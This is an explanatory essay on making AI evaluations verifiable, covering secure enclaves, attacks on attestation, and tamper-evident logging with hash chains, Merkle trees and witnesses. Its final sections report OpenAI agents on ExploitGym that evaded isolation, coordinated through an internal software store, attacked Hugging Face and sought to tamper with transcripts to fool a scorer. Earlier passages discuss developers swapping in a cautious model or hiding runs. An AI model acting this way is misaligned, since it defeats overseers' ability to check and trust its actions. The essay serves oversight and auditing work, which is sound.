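Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) first tried a GPU enclave for AI evaluation in 2024, in a pilot their staff took part in and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. The test ran on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

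Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Agreeing on the computation took people far longer, even though the test was tiny.

Both sides had to read and sign all the code, so the evaluator could see the model's whole architecture. This was harmless for GPT-2, whose design is public, but a developer would probably not accept it for its newest model. Bucknall and colleagues add that the pilot was limited to benchmarking. It therefore did not show that an enclave could support deeper tests, such as examining what happens inside a model as it answers.

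The 2026 tests involved real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google DeepMind had let outside evaluators test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. AVERI, the nonprofit auditing institute where Brundage works, used reserve questions that no model had ever processed from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google DeepMind could not see the model's responses either. In AVERI's part of the exercise, its staff decrypted and judged the responses.

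These tests ran on an H100 GPU and an Intel processor in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the computing overhead. If that figure holds in practice, overhead is no longer a serious objection to evaluating models of this size inside secure hardware. Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

They also admit three gaps in the protection:

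- Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source functions would have been too much work, so outsiders could not inspect all of Google's code. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Google publishes the source and the expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, but nobody else can reproduce the individual builds, because they require private signing keys.
- Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

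AVERI therefore still had to trust Google for part of what the enclave was supposed to prove. Isaac and colleagues say without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical report supports a somewhat weaker claim, that Google could not see them unless it subverted its own system or its uninspected code leaked them. That is still more protection than an ordinary API gives.

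In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect the data in a remote evaluation, but did not know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. The Llama prototype and the Gemini tests largely resolve that doubt for models that fit on one machine. Larger models need many GPUs working together. Nvidia describes its new server rack, which links 72 GPUs, as the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment", according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. The 2024 pilot's report warns that large clusters create a new risk, since the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal details of the model.

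### When the developer owns the machine

Trask and colleagues argue that the machine's operator and the chip's maker would have to collude to break an enclave. That is reassuring when the operator is a cloud company with no interest in the result. In the Gemini tests, however, Google was both the operator and the developer under review, so by this argument it would have needed only the chipmakers' help to read the questions.

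Physical attacks published in 2025 weaken that argument further. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that university researchers with access to the hardware defeated attestation on widely used Intel and AMD processors, and through those processors on NVIDIA's GPUs, without the chipmakers' cooperation.

A developer that used such an attack on its own server could send the evaluator a genuine-looking report that lists the expected software while the server ran something else. The signature, hashes and random number would all pass the evaluator's checks, and the evaluator would send its questions to a program that copies them. The developer could also have a more cautious model answer the questions.

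| Property | If the chip and the approved code work as intended | If the developer has defeated the attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality of test data | Protected | Lost |
| Identity of the tested model | The hash identifies the weights; linking them to the public's model takes a further check | Lost |
| Integrity of records | The signed result is tied to one model and one test | Lost for anything the enclave signed |
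| Completeness of records | Covers this run only | Covers nothing reliably |
| Freedom to report | Not protected | Not protected |

There is no evidence that Google or any other AI developer has done this. An attack in a large data centre would also be hard to keep quiet. The Ritual engineer points out that several people would have to get the equipment past guards and install it on a live server, and any of them might talk. The argument that staff would expose a lie is fairly strong here because the attack would be so plainly fraudulent.

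An enclave on the developer's premises is therefore still useful. A developer can keep questions sent through an ordinary API by leaving its normal logging on, but to get them from an enclave, someone has to break into the company's own hardware. This protects well against honest mistakes and remote intruders, somewhat against a single dishonest employee, and not much against a company that has decided to cheat.

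The evaluator also bears almost all the risk when the developer hosts the enclave. The developer's weights stay in its own building, so an attack on the hardware exposes only the evaluator's secrets. If the evaluator hosted the enclave, the weights would be at risk instead, which gives the developer a good reason to refuse that arrangement.

### The chipmakers' position

Intel and AMD consider these physical attacks outside their threat model, the list of attacks a product is supposed to withstand. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fixes for this reason. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the latest research does not change its position.

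The security expert Bruce Schneier replies in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to guard against. The chipmakers' position is easier to defend for an ordinary cloud customer, who mostly worries about hackers and other customers and can rely on the data centre's guards to keep strangers out. An evaluator using the developer's own machines cannot rely on the guards in the same way, because they work for the company under review.

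A chipmaker may still fix a flaw that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced protective updates for a different attack that needed physical access, which AMD also considered outside the threat model. Chipmakers also fix flaws that an operator could exploit through software alone. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes one that an administrator could exploit on some recent processors. The attestation report includes the firmware version, so an evaluator should refuse any machine that lacks the latest fixes. That check won't help against physical attacks that have no fix.

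### Keeping the hardware out of the developer's hands

The most direct remedy is to put the machine in a data centre that neither side controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports similar advice for enclave users in general, which is to choose cloud providers with independent physical security. With an enclave, the neutral intermediary that Bucknall and colleagues suggested would only have to guard the hardware, without seeing anything inside it. The developer would still have to keep its weights in someone else's building, within reach of the same physical attacks. A cloud company that had invested in the developer or competed with it would be a poor choice.

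The evaluator also needs to know that the enclave is in that building. A standard attestation report identifies the chip and the software but not the location. The Ritual engineer cites Google's ordinary protected virtual machines on Intel chips. Google publishes their firmware, so someone could run it in a basement and produce a report that looks the same as one from a Google data centre. Confidential Space, the service Google used for the Gemini tests, adds Google's signature, which helps against someone impersonating Google but not against Google itself.

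Intel advises anyone who relies on an enclave to understand how the machine is physically protected, and says owners can show which machines they control. It has also published a standard way for an operator to sign a statement that it has custody of a particular processor, though the Ritual engineer's post said the tools for this were not yet available. Such a statement could reassure an evaluator if it came from a neutral operator, but one from the developer would only confirm that the developer has physical control of the machine, which is the risk the evaluator is worried about.

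If the machine has to stay with the developer, a tamper-detecting enclosure could help. Banks protect keys in sealed modules that erase them when someone opens the case. An enclosure around an AI server would have to cover the memory as well as the processor, and someone other than the developer would have to install it. A signing key that the developer copied before installation would still work afterwards, so the evaluator would need to track the machine from the factory or have the chip generate a new key once the case was sealed.

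Inspection has the same difficulty, because a visitor can look for added equipment and record each chip's identity but cannot easily rule out an attack last month or next week. Seals and unannounced visits would reduce this problem. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation in principle because it allows direct oversight, but they think governments may resist foreign inspectors for fear of espionage. Inspection is probably more realistic where the developer, the machine and the evaluator are all in the same country.

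The remaining option is to run the same test on chips from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose each of three systems has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that all three are compromised, leaving no uncompromised system to contradict a false result, is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But every system holds the questions, and the chance that at least one leaks them is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An evaluator could reduce the damage by repeating only questions it is willing to have leaked. It should compare overall scores rather than individual answers, since different hardware can produce slightly different answers.

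The calculation assumes independent failures, so it doesn't apply if the developer owns all three machines. A company willing to attack one could attack the others, and the 2025 research covered both Intel and AMD. Using different manufacturers protects against a flaw in one product, but the machines also need different owners to protect against a dishonest one.

### Trust in the chipmaker and the code

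Even in a neutral building, the evaluator depends on the chipmaker. The manufacturer vouches for each chip's signing key and writes the lowest layers of firmware, which outsiders cannot rebuild from source. Trask and colleagues argue that these layers are the same for every customer, so an operator cannot alter them to target one evaluator. This is a reasonable defence against a targeted attack, but it does not protect the evaluator from a flaw in the firmware that all customers share.

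The evaluator also depends on the people who read the code. A reviewer might miss an error message that includes the text of a question, and the enclave would then send out that question even though every signature was valid. Reviewers' independence matters more when fewer people can read the code. AVERI accepted Google's uninspected code on behalf of everyone who reads its results, and OpenMined, whose software managed the approvals, thanks Google for early funding and support. A review by someone with no connection to the developer would be more convincing, though neither fact suggests that AVERI or OpenMined did poor work.

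The code also needs careful checking because the model being tested might tamper with it. Trask and colleagues speculate that if an advanced model tried to alter its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. Detecting such a change would require additional software, because the hashes are computed when the programs load. An agent that found a way to run commands inside the enclave might change the programs afterwards, just as an administrator with remote access could. Schnabl and colleagues partly address this by running the model and the test code in a sandbox, a restricted area within the enclave. An evaluator that tests agents needs such a barrier even if it trusts the developer.

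A valid signature also covers only one run. Trask and colleagues cite research finding that one leading lab tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and published the best score. A developer could do the same with an enclave, and each of the 27 results would be genuine. To find out about the other 26, an evaluator would need a record of all the runs, and the developer would have to be unable to edit that record without detection.

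## Logs that reveal later changes

A record of all 27 runs would help an evaluator only if the developer could not secretly remove 26 of them later. The developer controls the computers that hold the record, so an outsider can't prevent deletions but can arrange to detect them.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" as a claim that companies commonly make about their agents. No cryptographic method can make a log tamper-proof, meaning that nobody can alter it. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, explained in the late 1990s that preventing deletion takes write-once hardware, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. Someone can still alter a tamper-evident log, but a person who holds the right piece of information can detect the change.

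Access controls also protect logs by limiting who can change them. Anthropic's log of staff access to stored conversations is protected this way. But someone at the company sets the permissions, and if that person edits an entry, an outsider who reads the log later will see nothing wrong. Cryptographic evidence lets the outsider check the log for changes without relying on the company's permissions.

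### A chain of hashes

Suppose a developer keeps an incident log with 40 entries. The logging software stores each entry with a hash, which it computes from the entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Changing one word in entry 12 changes h₁₂, which changes h₁₃, and so on up to h₄₀. The last hash, called the head, therefore depends on the text and order of all 40 entries. Anyone who knows the correct head can recompute the chain from the entries and see whether the result matches.

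The idea comes from Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They wanted to prove when somebody had written a document, such as a description of an invention. They compared the problem to a laboratory notebook, whose pages are numbered and sewn in so that it is hard to add or remove one later. In their scheme, a client sends a timestamping service the hash of a document rather than the document itself. The service adds the date, signs the result and returns it as a certificate.

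A dishonest service could still sign a false date, so each certificate also contains data from the one before it. The service can't backdate a new document to last March, because other clients already hold the certificates from last March and the new document's hash is not in them. It can't give a document a date next March either, because the certificate would need data from requests nobody has made yet. Haber and Stornetta found one remaining way to cheat, which is to invent a chain of certificates so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

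Publishing the head in a newspaper makes replacing the chain impractical, because a forger would also have to change the copies in libraries and people's homes. The company Surety has used this method since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) shows photographs of Haber with a copy of the New York Times that contains the current hash.

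### Why the head has to leave the company

A developer that holds the only copy of a chain can replace it, just as it could replace a single hash. For example, it can edit entry 12 and recompute hashes 12 to 40, and the new chain will pass every check. Signing the head does not prevent this, because the developer has the signing key and can also sign the new head.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this on a prototype logger for AI agents. They edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten places in a log of 10,000 events. They also created forks, in which two versions of the log share a beginning and then diverge, each with valid hashes, as happens when someone rewrites the chain.

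| Type of log | Median time per event | Storage per event | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| Hash chain and Merkle tree | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with heads stored on a public blockchain | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the last entry because no later hash depended on it. The Merkle tree, described below, detected those changes. Neither structure could detect a fork until the researchers stored the heads elsewhere.

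The events were synthetic, so the perfect detection rates mainly show that the mathematics works as expected, and are weaker evidence of how the system would fare against a determined attacker. The overheads are more informative. About one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds or more, because the system was building a tree and signing the result, but that is still short compared with most of what an agent does, so speed is not a good reason to keep a plain log. Computing time wouldn't hinder a forger either, since at 48 microseconds per event, a developer could recompute a chain of 100,000 events in about five seconds.

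The developer can send the head to a timestamping authority, a company that signs hashes along with the date, so that the date does not depend on the developer's clock. The developer can also store the head on a public blockchain, a ledger that many unconnected computers maintain. Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. They estimate that storing a head for every 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum network, but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. They acknowledge that a timestamping authority or a public log may be simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. An evaluator and a developer have usually signed a contract before testing starts, so the developer can just send the evaluator the head. Publishing it as well would help readers who trust neither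 of them.

The developer can still rewrite anything it has logged since it last sent out a head. If an agent produces one event per second and the developer sends a head every 100 events, the developer has at most 100 seconds to do this. If it sends one head a day, it has up to a day, which may be long enough to find an embarrassing run and replace it. The contract should therefore specify how often heads are due, and the evaluator should ask about any that arrive late.

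Schneier and Kelsey designed a different protection, for a machine that is trustworthy at first but that an attacker may later take over. The machine adds to each log entry a code computed with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. Nobody can feasibly reverse the hash, so an intruder who takes over at 3 p.m. gets the current key but not the keys that protected the morning's entries. A trusted machine elsewhere has the first key and can recompute all the others, so it will detect any change to the morning's entries the next time it receives the log. Entries written after 3 p.m. are worthless as evidence, because the intruder can compute valid codes for them.

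This would work well against an agent that escapes from its test environment, or an employee who gains access after an incident. It wouldn't work against a developer that has run the machine from the beginning, because the developer could have kept a copy of the first key.

### A Merkle tree with eight entries

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the party keeping the log is dishonest, so only frequent checks can keep it honest. Checking a hash chain requires a lot of data. An auditor might have to download 800 MB to confirm that one event is in a chain of 80 million. Crosby and Wallach's tree-based log needs a proof of only 3 KB.

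A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one hash, called the root, is left. This example uses a toy hash function simple enough to check by hand. It combines two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. The hashes of the eight log entries in the example are 12, 45, 78, 23, 56, 90, 34 and 66.

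| Entries covered | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351 | 51 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 × 78 + 7 × 23 = 395 | 95 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 × 56 + 7 × 90 = 798 | 98 |
| 7 and 8 | 3 × 34 + 7 × 66 = 564 | 64 |
| 1 to 4 | 3 × 51 + 7 × 95 = 818 | 18 |
| 5 to 8 | 3 × 98 + 7 × 64 = 742 | 42 |
| 1 to 8 (the root) | 3 × 18 + 7 × 42 = 348 | 48 |

Suppose an evaluator holds the root, 48, and the developer hands over entry 3. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the developer supplies an inclusion proof, which here consists of three hashes: 23 (entry 4), 51 (entries 1 and 2) and 42 (entries 5 to 8). The evaluator hashes entry 3 itself and gets 78. It combines 78 with 23 to get 95, then 51 with 95 to get 18, then 18 with 42 to get 48, which matches the root. If the developer had altered entry 3 so that its hash was 79, the same steps would have given 98, 39 and finally 11, which doesn't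 match the root.

The evaluator sees only entry 3 and three hashes. A developer can therefore prove that one transcript is in the log without showing the others, which may contain customers' conversations.

The same tree can show that the log has only grown. Suppose the evaluator saved the root, 18, when the log had four entries. To prove that the eight-entry log extends the earlier one, the developer only needs to supply one more hash, 42. The evaluator combines 18 with 42, gets 48, the root of the eight-entry log, and knows that the first four entries are still the same. This is called a consistency proof, and it is this short because four is a power of two. In general, a consistency proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes.

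A cheat could easily find a number that makes the toy formula's sums come out right, but this isn't feasible with SHA-256. Real systems also hash single entries slightly differently from pairs, so nobody can pass one off as the other.

Each additional hash in an inclusion proof doubles the size of the log the proof can cover, so 20 hashes are enough for 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes up 640 bytes. The prototype that Crosby and Wallach built in 2009 could add 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware did the signing.

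### What the proofs establish

Suppose a timestamping authority signed the root of a developer's log at noon on 3 June. In September, the developer hands over a transcript with a valid inclusion proof for that root. The evaluator knows that the transcript existed by noon on 3 June and has not changed since. A consistency proof between the June and September roots would also show that the developer has not replaced, removed or reordered any of the June entries in the later log.

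The timestamp shows only that the transcript existed by that date. The developer could have written the transcript in May, edited it for a week and then logged it. Haber and Stornetta therefore advise treating a timestamp only as evidence that nobody has backdated the document, unless the document is created and stamped in a single step. For an evaluation, the logging software should therefore hash each event as it happens, before anyone can read and change the record.

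As with a single hash, the proofs don't show that the entries were true, and they don't show that the log was complete either.

A developer can also fail to produce an entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that if the only copy of an event is lost, the stored root still shows that a log existed, but nobody can recover the event from it. An evaluator then knows that something is missing and can demand an explanation, but does not have the evidence.

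### Split views and witnesses

A developer that reports to two outside parties can also cheat by showing each a different log, which is called a split view. It might show METR a log with 40 incidents and a regulator a log with 39. Each log has its own roots, and its inclusion and consistency proofs are all valid for that log. METR and the regulator would discover this as soon as they compared roots for the same date, but they may not know of each other, or may have signed agreements that stop them from comparing.

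A witness compares roots for METR and the regulator. It keeps the last root it signed for each log. When the log's keeper sends a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new root only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. METR and the regulator accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. The developer can't get an honest witness to sign both the log with 40 incidents and the one with 39.

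The number of signatures required matters because the developer might show two conflicting versions of the log to different groups of witnesses. Suppose there are five witnesses and a valid root needs three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least one member, so the developer cannot get both versions signed if all five witnesses are honest. If a root needs four signatures, any two groups share at least three members, and the scheme works even if two witnesses are dishonest. In general, two groups of *k* out of *n* witnesses share at least 2*k* − *n* members, and this overlap must be larger than the number of dishonest witnesses. With a higher threshold, however, fewer witnesses going offline could stop the log from getting its signatures.

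A developer has little reason to refuse witnesses on grounds of secrecy, because witnesses see the roots, the proofs and the number of entries, but none of the contents. The number of entries could be sensitive in a log that held only incident reports, since anyone could watch it grow. Mixing incident reports with routine records would hide how many incident reports there are.

Witness networks already exist on a small scale. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes an early one, OmniWitness, which covered logs for the Go programming language, Android software and the signing service Sigstore. Its successor runs on 15 purpose-built devices looked after by trusted people around the world. A single team, TrustFabric, operates that network, and Transparency.dev says more independent operators would make it stronger. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page lists two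 witnesses of its own, one for testing and one for staging, the last step before full service.

### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is the best evidence of how public logs work in practice. When someone visits a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that vouches for its identity. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false ones. Engineers then designed a system that would bring such certificates to light:

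1. The authority submits each certificate to public logs, which several independent organisations run as Merkle trees.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which promises to include the certificate.
3. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with receipts from at least two logs.
4. Organisations called monitors download the logs, recompute the roots and alert website owners to certificates they did not ask for.

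Logging doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but the authority has to leave public evidence of it. agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) reports that this evidence has led to several untrustworthy authorities being removed from the list that browsers accept. Before the logs existed, false certificates usually went unnoticed.

*Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), by the large network company Cloudflare, describes twelve certificates that the certificate authority Fina issued for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no sign of misuse. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after strangers discussed one online.

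Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to notice the certificates, because it runs a monitoring service for its customers. But its system did not send alerts for certificates of this type. It also produced too many alerts for staff to review, so they had not switched it on for every Cloudflare domain. Cloudflare adds that the discovery was lucky, because the software that uses this service doesn't require receipts, and Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs without breaking anything. An AI evaluator could easily repeat Cloudflare's mistake by collecting a developer's roots every day without checking them.

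The logs themselves also fail. On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter, a monitor run by Andrew Ayer, calculated the root for the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022. The result did not match the root that the log had signed. Ayer traced the mismatch to one wrong bit in the hash of a single certificate, probably caused by a hardware error or a cosmic ray. The operator couldn't repair the log without either finding a certificate that matched the wrong hash or signing a second root for the same number of entries. Browsers soon stopped relying on Yeti 2022 for new certificates. Website visitors were not affected, because each certificate also had receipts from other logs.

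Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures since 2016, 16 of them fatal to the log. Four of the fatal failures involved inconsistent roots, which a split view would also produce. All four came from operators' mistakes: one operator used a live log's key for a test log, one botched a recovery, and one connected a test log to a live database, which ruined two logs. Outsiders can and do detect inconsistent logs, but an evaluator who finds one should not assume fraud. A developer that depends on tamper-evident logs should also keep at least two, because one faulty bit can ruin a log permanently.

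None of these cases involved a log operator that deliberately showed different versions of the log to different people. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the system's technical specification, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling admit that a misbehaving log could get around the system's checks this way. They therefore say that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedy to other work. An AI developer's log would need witnesses from the start, because the developer has a stronger motive to mislead than an organisation that only stores other people's certificates.

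Browsers also help enforce Certificate Transparency by rejecting certificates without valid receipts. agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) identifies 16 authorities that mishandled a change of logs. Some or all major browsers then rejected their certificates, which gave the authorities an immediate reason to fix the problem. This advantage is hard to reproduce for AI because an AI agent's command usually works just as well if the developer never logs it.

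### Logs for AI systems

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which is in everyday use, comes closest to the browsers' rule. Its servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for a user's own device. Apple publishes a hash of each release of the server software in a public log. Before sending a request, the user's device uses remote attestation to check that the server is running a release from the log, and it sends nothing to a server that fails. The system relies on hardware that Apple controls, so it has the weakness of any enclave on the operator's own premises. Its log lists software releases but doesn't record what happened during a request, so a similar log would help an evaluator identify a system but not investigate an incident.

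Companies have also started to sign the models they publish. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites NVIDIA's statement that it signs every model in its NGC catalogue, under a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation. The specification allows publishers to use Sigstore, which records signatures and the signers' identities in a public log (*Sentry*, 2025). A publisher that uses Sigstore to sign two different files under the same model name therefore leaves evidence of both. But the specification also permits ordinary signing keys, so a signed model may not have an entry in any log.

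The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on a more general system called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. A company signs a statement about a product, such as the result of a security test. A logging service checks that the statement meets its rules, adds it to a tamper-evident log and returns a receipt that anyone can verify. For an AI model, the statement could be an evaluation report. SCITT makes it hard for the company to deny later that it made the statement, but does not check whether the statement is true.

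Another IETF draft, on how agents prove that they have permission to act, says that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". Zhao points out that this binds only people who implement the draft, which is unfinished and has no legal force. Zhao also gives an example in which the requirement may achieve little. An invented company has a signed and hash-chained agent log, but no outsider holds a head of the hash chain, so Zhao recommends giving one to another party.

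Most other work on AI logs is still at the stage of proposals and prototypes:

- *Atlas* (2025) would log each step in a model's production, from the datasets to the finished model, with signed records of what changed.
- *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of a complete agent run with a signature and an outside timestamp, and adds it to a Merkle tree.
- *Right to History* (2026) applies the design of Certificate Transparency to the actions an agent takes on a computer, at the level of the operating system.
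- *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) logs the signed descriptions of the tools that an agent may use. Its guarantee holds only if someone preserves the roots and exports them.

None of these systems logs a leading developer's evaluation runs or incident reports. A developer could start with a much simpler system: at the end of each day, it could put the hashes of all new transcripts and incident reports into a Merkle tree and send the root to every evaluator it works with. A single 32-byte root would cover thousands of files. The technology has existed since the 1990s, so a developer that declines can't reasonably blame cost or technical difficulty.

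### Deleting content without breaking the log

Developers must sometimes delete data they have logged. Transcripts of real use can contain personal data, which people in the European Union can often require a company to erase under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An evaluator's questions may be subject to zero data retention. If the log itself contained this text, the developer could not delete it without breaking the chain.

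The usual remedy is to put only the hash in the log and keep the text somewhere else. The developer can then delete the text without breaking any proofs, because the hash stays in the log. This also makes tamper-evident logs compatible with zero data retention. The evaluator keeps the transcript of its private test and the developer keeps only the hash, which either can later use to show whether a disputed transcript is genuine.

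A plain hash may still reveal short or predictable text. A modern graphics card can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers and find the match in under a minute. The logging software should therefore add a long random number to each text before hashing it, and store that number with the text. Once the developer has deleted both, nobody can test guesses against the hash.

Developers can also encrypt the text and later destroy the key, which is easier than finding every backup copy. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls which tools an agent may use. Its log keeps the hash and the outcome of each decision. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted text, marks the entry as redacted and records the redaction as a new event in the chain.

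Bindschaedler and colleagues generate a separate key for each event from a key that covers a whole batch of events. This lets an auditor read selected events without being able to read the rest of the batch. However, deleting only one event's key has no lasting effect, because the developer can generate it again from the batch key. The developer must instead save the keys of the events it wants to keep, then destroy the batch key. The batch keys come from one master secret, so that secret must not survive in a form that could recreate them.

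Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether this satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details could identify someone. Their log keeps the time and tool name for each event even after the text is gone. A regulator might consider those details harmless for a file search but not for a query to a medical database.

Crosby and Wallach offer a way to remove old entries altogether. Each entry carries labels, such as an expiry date, and the tree summarises these labels at every level up to the root. The log's keeper can then prove that it deleted only entries the agreed rule allowed.

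A developer can also use a deletion duty as an excuse to erase an embarrassing transcript. An ordinary log would leave no sign that the transcript existed, but a log of hashes shows that it did and, if the system records redactions, when the developer erased it. The evaluator still can't tell what the transcript contained or whether the developer had to delete it. An evaluator should therefore find out the retention period at the start and ask for the transcripts it needs before that period ends.

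## Records that are false or missing from the start

Sealing a log afterwards cannot correct records that were false when the software made them, or add events that the software never recorded.

An agent may copy a password file but disguise the command as a harmless one. The resulting log entry is false, but its hash, timestamp and witness signatures are as valid as a true entry's. The evaluator needs other evidence to tell the two apart, such as a separate record of what data left the machine at that moment.

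A hash chain also can't reveal an incident that nobody logged, because it exposes only the removal of entries it once contained.

Whether a set of records is complete also depends on the question it is used to answer. All the transcripts from one week of testing may be enough to show what the agents did that week, but not when they started doing it. An evaluator who calls a set complete should say which question it is complete for.

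In the outside investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some of the records were false, and most were missing at first.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way, which means many agents had an impossible task.

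OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for each other in an internal software store. By 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to METR, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most seem to have been looking for information about how the test's scoring program worked.

The agents had a reason to falsify their records, because they had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that a grader would read each transcript to check how the agent obtained the string. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but at least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. In the cases METR saw, their stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

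### The terms of the investigation

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. OpenAI planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice, so they spent six days on its premises.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June, when it said a model had first gained administrator rights over the software store, to 13 July, when it said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. This left out a lot of activity that OpenAI itself reported. Agents had used improvised message boards in training since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

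The two sides also agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions in a proposal METR had recently published. The Decoder reports that the proposal was for companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious investigated in depth. The agreement left out three of the proposal's topics: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

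The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, so OpenAI's staff extracted the datasets they asked for. They also could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a syndicated New York Times article, adds that the investigators could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits.

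OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. On the report's first page, they state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. They could therefore warn readers about a damaging redaction without revealing what it hid, though readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

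### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

The evidence grew with each request.

| Visit | Records provided | How OpenAI chose the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, then about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | Searches for signs of the steps in the intrusion |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts | As before |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, making about 1,300 in total | A text search for the message board's address in ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July |

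The first selection of data was a sensible way to find the intrusion, but the investigators could not estimate from it what had been left out. On 3 August they asked for broader data. They also offered to proceed with what they had if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose to proceed with the existing data because collecting everything would have taken substantial extra time.

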